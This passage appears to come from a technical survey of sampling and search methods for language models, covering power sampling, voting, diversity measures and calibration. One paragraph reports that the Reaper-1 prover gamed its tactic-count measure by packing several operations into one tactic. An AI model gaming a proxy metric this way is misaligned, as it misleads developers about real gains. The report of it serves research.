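Dividing by p cancels the model's probabilities, so the target distribution is proportional to R^β and differs from the posterior. With a binary reward, the four working programs in the earlier example would each have a probability of 0.25, whereas the posterior gives A twice the probability of D. Removing the model's probabilities makes sense for discovery, because ordinary sampling already finds the solutions to which the model gives high probability.

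Gideoni and Gal tested the method on three kinds of task:

- **Regular expressions.** A small model had 100,000 samples to find a pattern that accepts some strings and rejects others. The new method succeeded almost twice as often as independent sampling.
- **Competition programming.** On 300 LiveCodeBench problems, it solved about 30% with 50 programs per problem, while two standard evolutionary algorithms needed about 100.
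- **Mathematical bounds.** With 5,000 programs per problem, it matched or beat independent sampling on all nine problems. For packing circles, where higher is better, it reached 2.63598 against 2.62304.

The first result is weaker than it looks because a search run took 7.2 minutes, compared with 3.0 for independent sampling. In the same time, independent sampling could draw 2.4 times as many patterns, which would raise a success rate of 25% to about 50%. The programming test compares evolutionary algorithms only with each other, so it doesn't show whether search beats independent sampling on code. The bounds are the best evidence for search. They have no passing threshold, and a program that improves the bound slightly gives the next round a better starting point.

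It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from matching a distribution. In the first two tasks, the reward is the exponential of the share of tests passed, and β is 1,000. Passing one more test out of 20 therefore multiplies a program's weight by e⁵⁰, so the selection is nearly the same as always taking the program that passes the most tests and breaking ties in favour of improbable programs.

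The theory doesn't ensure a close match at these settings either. The leading error in each step is about the chi-squared divergence between the target and the model's proposals, divided by the batch size N. If the target contains only successes and one in every thousand of the model's proposals succeeds, that divergence is at least 999. With the batches of eight in the programming test, the error term is at least about 125, far too large for the approximation to be meaningful. GFlowNets, a training method with a similar target, had a low success rate on the regular expressions, so the target alone doesn't explain the gains.

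### When successes become training data

The distribution of successes matters again when developers train the next model on them. Repeated best-of-n with a binary reward samples exactly from the posterior, so training on those samples teaches the model to imitate its successes in proportion to how likely it already was to produce them. If the training data comes from a search instead, the model learns to imitate the kinds of successes that the search tends to find.

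BFS-Prover counters this by removing problems that a beam search can already solve and collecting proofs of the rest with randomly sampled tactics. In the successor, Xin and colleagues found that after many rounds the model settled into a fixed style of proof and stopped improving. They discard the tactics that the model found most and least probable, have the current model prove the old problems again, and train a fresh model on the new proofs. The fresh model does worse at first and then overtakes the old one.

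Reaper-1 is an example of selection that favours one kind of success, in this case proofs with few tactics. The last stage of its training keeps at most two proofs per theorem, those with the lowest estimated tactic count. On 151 problems that three versions of the model all solved, the average proof shrank from 21.7 steps before reinforcement learning to 5.2 after it. Meanwhile, the median time Lean took to evaluate a step rose from 12 to 43 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues report that the model increasingly packed several operations into one tactic, which can lower the tactic count without reducing the work. Lean accepted all of these proofs, so checking correctness exactly didn't prevent the model from exploiting tactic count, an inexact measure of proof length.

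## Diversity, voting and calibration

When an exact checker is available, one correct output is enough. When there is no such checker, or a question has several good answers, a user can generate a set of outputs and look through the alternatives, or take a majority vote and treat the size of the majority as a measure of confidence. These uses depend on how often each answer appears. Unlike search, a sampler is meant to produce each answer with the right frequency.

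### Wording, method and answer

Suppose a model solves the same algebra problem ten times. The ten texts may differ only in wording, they may use different methods to reach the same answer, or they may disagree about the answer. Entropy, the average of minus the log-probability, separates these kinds of diversity. If a text determines its own method and final answer, then

H(text) = H(answer) + H(method | answer) + H(text | method, answer)

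The last term measures variety of wording. A model that writes ten equally likely phrasings of one solution has an entropy of log 10, or 2.3 nats, all of which comes from differences in wording.

| Measure | What it tracks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct texts, entropy of texts | Mostly wording | Whether the methods or answers differ |
| Distinct answers, entropy of answers | Variety of answers | Different routes to one answer |
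| Spread of embeddings | Whatever differences the embedding network registers | Differences it was not trained to register |
| Pass@k | The chance that at least one output is correct | Variety among the correct outputs |

People often read pass@k as a measure of diversity. For independent outputs to one problem, however, it depends only on the chance C that a single output is correct:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − C)^k

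A model that always writes the same correct proof has a perfect pass@k score. Over a benchmark, pass@k shows how evenly a model's successes are spread across the problems. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% at every k, while one that solves every problem half the time scores 50% at k = 1 and 99.6% at k = 8.

An embedding network maps each text to a vector, and similar texts get vectors that point in similar directions. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) scores a set of texts by the determinant of its matrix of pairwise similarities. For two texts with similarity c, the determinant is 1 − c², which falls from 0.75 at a similarity of 0.5 to 0.19 at 0.9. The method draws a pool of candidates and picks a set with probability proportional to this determinant times the quality of each member. Independent sampling does not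 penalize similarity in this way, even when it draws from the exact posterior.

On GSM8K, picking ten solutions almost entirely for diversity raised the log determinant, an embedding-based measure of diversity, from −20.0 to −9.6 compared with the ordinary sampling that had the best coverage. The added diversity didn't help find correct answers. Pass@10 fell from 92.5% to 91.5%, and the share of correct solutions fell from 68.2% to 50.2%.

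Diversity is more useful when a question has several right answers. "Show me employees with managers in the NYC office" could mean employees whose managers work in New York, or New York employees who have managers. On database questions like this, the method gave a better trade-off between covering the possible readings and avoiding wrong queries than picking one candidate from each cluster of similar ones. But the method can only select from candidates the model has generated, and these pools contained at most 42% of the annotated readings on average. The method recovered only about half of those.

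### Voting adds up the paths to an answer

Suppose the correct answer to the algebra problem is 12. The model can generate three solutions that reach 12, each with probability 0.10, and one flawed solution that reaches 15, with probability 0.14. The remaining 0.56 is spread over 560 rare solutions, each with a different wrong answer.

The most likely output is the flawed solution, but the most likely answer is 12, which has a total probability of 0.30. Self-consistency, the usual name for voting among sampled solutions, estimates this total for each answer a and returns the largest:

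P(a) = sum of p(y) over all outputs y that end in a

Here p is the distribution the samples come from, which may be the base model, the posterior or a tilted distribution. A perfect search for the mode always returns 15, while a vote among enough samples returns 12.

Decision theory explains when each choice is right. Let u(y, y′) be the worth of returning y if y′ is what the user wanted. Minimum Bayes risk decoding returns the output with the highest expected worth,

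Σ_{y′} p(y′) × u(y, y′)

If u is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, this sum is p(y), and the best choice is the mode. Aboulalaâ objects that this rule scores all non-matching outputs the same, so a text with one word changed counts as badly as nonsense. If u is 1 when two outputs share a final answer and 0 otherwise, the sum is P(a), and the best choice is the winner of the vote.

Texts without a short answer have to be compared by a graded measure of similarity. Suppose three paraphrases of one reply have probability 0.2 each and a similarity of 0.8 to one another, while an unrelated reply has probability 0.4 and a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. The unrelated reply is the mode, but its expected similarity to a sampled reply is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46. Each paraphrase scores 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.56, so minimum Bayes risk returns a paraphrase. Comparing every pair among 1,024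 outputs takes about half a million comparisons, which is one reason Faria and Smith use a measure of word overlap that is quick to compute.

Voting helps only if the outputs differ and the correct answer gets the most votes. Ji and colleagues sampled 16 solutions to each MATH500 problem and chose the answer by vote. Voting raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-Math-7B from 36.2% to 46.2%, but the version trained with GRPO scored 49.2% with or without it. They attribute this lack of improvement to the loss of answer diversity in reinforcement learning. When a wrong answer has the largest total probability, adding more votes makes that answer more likely to win.

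### Coverage after power sampling

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du) found that power sampling did not reduce coverage, even though it favours outputs to which the base model already assigns high probability. The paper compared power sampling with the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and with a version of that model trained with GRPO. On MATH500, the GRPO model was slightly ahead for a single output, but power sampling had the higher pass@k from k = 2 onward, and the GRPO model's curve flattened. Power sampling also stayed above the base model until the two curves met at large k.

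The results on GPQA's science questions were similar. On HumanEval's programming problems, the GRPO model stayed ahead of the base model until k = 16. Karan and Du suggest that a loss of diversity shows only at larger k on HumanEval because many different programs can pass the tests.

These curves compare equal numbers of outputs, although power sampling uses more tokens for each one. Comparing one power sample with eight or nine draws from the base model would be fairer. The coverage result describes the outputs the sampler produced, so doubts about whether the sampler reaches its target don't affect that result.

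Ji and colleagues also counted repeated answers among eight outputs for each of 100 MATH500 problems. The duplicate rate was 58.3% for low-temperature sampling, 62.5% for their faster power sampler and 83.3% for the GRPO model. If the rate is the share of answers that repeat an earlier one, the GRPO model averaged about 1.3 different answers per problem and the power sampler averaged 3.0. Some repetition is desirable, since a model that is usually right will often give the same correct answer.

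### Temperature for tokens and for whole outputs

Low-temperature sampling sharpens the distribution over each token separately, while power sampling sharpens the distribution over whole outputs. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* calls these local and global annealing. The choice between them also affects which answer wins a vote.

In an example from Ji and colleagues, a model adding 2 and 2 first chooses to plan with probability 0.4 or to guess with probability 0.6. A plan leads to the right answer 95% of the time and a guess 55% of the time, so 71% of ordinary outputs are right. At α = 4, local annealing raises this only to 74%, because it makes guessing, already the likelier first step, even more likely. Global annealing raises it to 86%, because the most likely complete output is a plan followed by the right answer.

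Global annealing does badly when the correct answer's probability is instead divided among many paths. *Reasoning with Sampling* proves a rule for first tokens that applies equally to answers. Suppose one answer has a single path with probability ε, and another has N equally likely paths with total probability ε′. Global annealing prefers the first answer whenever

ε > ε′ / N^(1 − 1/α)

At α = 4 and N = 16, the denominator is 8. An answer with one path can therefore beat an answer with nearly eight times its total probability.

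Local annealing can avoid this if the model states its answer before explaining it. In the algebra example, it would raise the totals 0.30 and 0.14 to the fourth power, and the model would answer 12 about 95% of the time. If the answer comes last and the solutions differ from the first token, local and global annealing give the same result, and 15 becomes the most likely answer.

### How sharpening can lose a vote

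In the algebra example, power sampling at α = 4 gives the three correct solutions a total probability of 0.44, the flawed one 0.56, and the rare ones almost none. This raises the accuracy of a single output from 30% to 44% and pass@8 from 94% to 99%. But a vote over many samples now returns the flawed solution's answer, 15, instead of the correct answer, 12.

Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found this effect in practice in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*. They drew eight outputs per problem from each of three models. Equal voting gives every output one vote. Their Power rule weights each output by its base probability cubed, so the weighted base-model samples estimate the power distribution at α = 4. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with their fix, SoftSat, in the last column.

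| Benchmark | Model | One output | Equal votes | Power | SoftSat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench (programming) | Nemotron-4B | 17.5 | 24.4 | 22.5 | 24.6 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 34.4 | 36.6 | 38.3 | 37.7 |
| | Ministral-8B | 29.1 | 33.4 | 34.8 | 34.9 |
| LiveAoPSBench (mathematics) | Nemotron-4B | 21.5 | 34.1 | 15.7 | 33.1 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 59.2 | 64.7 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
| | Ministral-8B | 44.2 | 50.2 | 46.4 | 51.6 |
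| PHYSICS | Nemotron-4B | 18.9 | 23.9 | 16.9 | 23.6 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4 | 72.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| | Ministral-8B | 36.0 | 43.2 | 39.3 | 43.7 |

Power did worse than equal votes in seven of the nine settings, by up to 18.5 points. These included all six settings where outputs voted on a final answer. Programs have no short answer to count, so on BigCodeBench the researchers used a rule that picks the program most representative of the set. Power helped two of the three models there.

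Yang and colleagues identify two causes. The first, coverage mismatch, is the effect shown in the algebra example. Sharpening favors individually likely paths, while a vote depends on the total probability of all paths to an answer. In the setting they examined most closely, Power raised the average probability of correct outputs from 0.433 to 0.464, but the correct answer's average lead over its strongest rival fell from 0.132 to −0.072 on the same problems.

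The second cause, dose mismatch, is that the same α changes some problems far more than others. For α slightly above 1, the divergence from the base model is approximately

KL ≈ (α − 1)² / 2 × (variance of the outputs' log-probabilities)

At α = 1.05, this is about 0.005 nats if the standard deviation of the log-probabilities is 2 nats, and about 0.5 nats if it is 20.

The experiment also has a simpler explanation. At α = 4, an output that is 5 nats more probable than another gets about three million times its weight, so the weighted vote often just returns the most probable of the eight outputs. On mathematics and physics, the weighted vote did worse for Nemotron than picking one output at random. Nemotron's most probable outputs may have been unusually bad, as the most probable translations were in the exact-search studies.

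These results come from reweighting a small pool, not from fresh draws by a power sampler. Yang and colleagues compared a weighted vote with a vote among eight separate runs of Power-SMC, and the two agreed on 99.55% of 1,118 questions. However, the weighted vote used particles that Power-SMC had already steered, and the model answered 91% of the questions correctly. The comparison therefore gives little assurance that the two votes would agree if the weighted vote used base-model outputs on harder problems.

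SoftSat addresses both causes by replacing probability with rank. Let u be the share of the pool that is no more probable than a given output. Before some limits and rescaling, the output's weight is

exp( β × [1 − (1 − min(u/m, 1))²] )

Yang and colleagues set m = 0.75 and β = 1. The weight rises with rank and then levels off, so the top three of eight outputs get equal weight. Using ranks makes the adjustment the same size for every problem. SoftSat beat equally weighted voting in five settings, tied in one and lost in three, with differences between −1.0 and +1.5 points.

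Undoing the sharpening accounts for most of the repair. With eight outputs and an average weight of 1, the settings produce weights from 0.75 to about 1.15, so SoftSat mainly decides ties and very close votes. Larger pools may allow stronger weighting. For Ministral on BigCodeBench, the best β rose from 0.25 with four outputs to 2 with 32, although the researchers chose each β by its score on the benchmark itself.

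### What the frequency of an answer estimates

If 70% of a model's outputs give the same answer, it is tempting to conclude that the answer has a 70% chance of being right. The model is calibrated if this works on average, so that answers with a frequency of 70% are right 70% of the time. When the outputs come from a posterior sampler, the frequency of answer a estimates

P(a | accepted) = P(a) × P(accepted | a) / P(accepted)

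P(a) is the base model's total probability for the answer, and P(accepted | a) is the share of outputs with that answer that the reward model accepts. The result is the base model's probability for the answer, given that the reward model accepts the output. The formula has no term for whether the answer is correct.

Even a calibrated base model and a fairly good reward model can produce badly calibrated answer frequencies. Suppose every question has two candidate answers, and the base model gives them calibrated probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. For each question, the reward model accepts every output with one answer and rejects every output with the other. The accepted answer is right for 80% of questions, but its frequency among the accepted outputs is always 100%.

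A graded tilt can correct this if its strength matches the reward model's reliability. A reward model that is right 80% of the time provides four-to-one evidence for the answer it scores higher. If that answer has a reward of 1 and the other 0, the tilt should multiply its weight by 4, which requires β = 1/log 4, or about 0.72. When the likelier answer gets the higher reward, its frequency rises from 60% to 2.4/2.8, or 86%, which is how often that answer is right in such cases. At β = 0.1 the frequency would be above 99.99%.

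Developers usually choose β for reasons other than calibration. Faria and Smith set it to 1 in one experiment and 0.5 in another so that their chain would accept about half of its proposals, which keeps the chain moving. There is no reason to expect these values to also give calibrated frequencies.

A frequency also has sampling error. With ten independent draws, the estimate of a true frequency of 70% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. The error is usually larger for outputs from one Markov chain or one particle filter, because many of them begin with the same text.

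### Calibration under plain sampling

The best evidence on answer frequencies comes from base models sampled without a reward. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled answers at temperature 1 and used another language model to group those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Calibration was unreliable in models trained to follow instructions and in base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

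They attribute this to the training objective. If a model gave its most likely answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer was right 60% of the time, lowering the answer's probability would reduce the training loss. Training should therefore remove such errors when they are easy to fix. To fix them, the model has to predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. That is plausible for a question about a capital city, but much less so for a problem whose answer emerges only after a page of reasoning.

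A poorly calibrated model can be underconfident rather than overconfident. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 40% of its solutions to every problem and scatters the rest over many wrong answers. Voting then always picks the right answer, although that answer gets only 40% of the votes.

Other studies found similar effects of later training. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that Llama 2's base model was well calibrated on individual phrasings of a question, while the chat version's answers depended more on the phrasing. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models and found that instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but calibration error by 13.1%. Adding the formatting that marks chat turns brought the total increase in calibration error to 15.8%.

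This is weak, indirect evidence about reward-weighted sampling. KL-regularised training has the same target as exact sampling from the tilted distribution, but trained models may miss that target, and their training usually includes other stages. Training can also reward calibration explicitly. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards a model for correct answers and for agreement among its outputs that tracks correctness.

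### Confidence from a search

A deterministic search gives the same answer on every run, so that answer's frequency is 100% whether the evidence for it is strong or weak. Random variation between runs doesn't make frequency a measure of the evidence, because the variation reflects the search settings. In tree search, for example, each branch's share of visits depends on the exploration constant and the number of simulations.

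The winning score is the highest of many, so it rises with the number of candidates even if none of them is correct. It therefore isn't a probability of being right either. If the scores of wrong outputs follow a normal distribution, the highest of 10 averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 100 averages about 2.5.

Beam search on likelihood is a partial exception, because it provides the model's probability for every output it keeps. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, use these probabilities to estimate how much the model's possible answers disagree with the one it gave. Sampling is wasteful for short answers, since 30% to 50% of the outputs can be duplicates. A beam contains no duplicates, so the method weights each output by its share of the beam's total probability.

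The beam's estimate has no random error, but it ignores everything outside the beam. If M outputs hold a total probability of m, the beam has the smaller mean squared error when

(1 − m) × |D_in − D_out| < σ/√M

D_in and D_out are the average disagreement inside and outside the beam, and σ is the standard deviation of the disagreement over all the model's outputs. For ten outputs, the condition always holds if the beam has more than 84% of the probability. The beam passed that threshold on 22.7% of 2,000 trivia questions. The condition can also hold when the beam has less of the probability. Fadeeva and colleagues report better uncertainty estimates from the beam than from sampling on six question-answering datasets.

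Answers in those tests had at most 20 tokens. When probability is spread over many long outputs, a beam can be very misleading. In the algebra example, a beam with the four most likely solutions holds 44% of the probability, so it would give the answer 12 a share of 0.30/0.44, or 68%, instead of 30%. A reward-guided beam could use the same formula with each weight multiplied by the tilt, but it would have the same weakness. Its shares would also estimate the probability the base model assigns to each answer given acceptance, not the probability that the answer is correct.

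No published study appears to compare the calibration of answer frequencies under plain sampling, reward-weighted sampling and reward-guided search on the same questions. Faria and Smith's comparison of voting, weighted voting and their sampler comes closest, but it measures accuracy. Until such a study exists, a user who wants probabilities from a guided decoder has to check its answer frequencies on questions with known answers, and repeat the check after changing the reward model or β.
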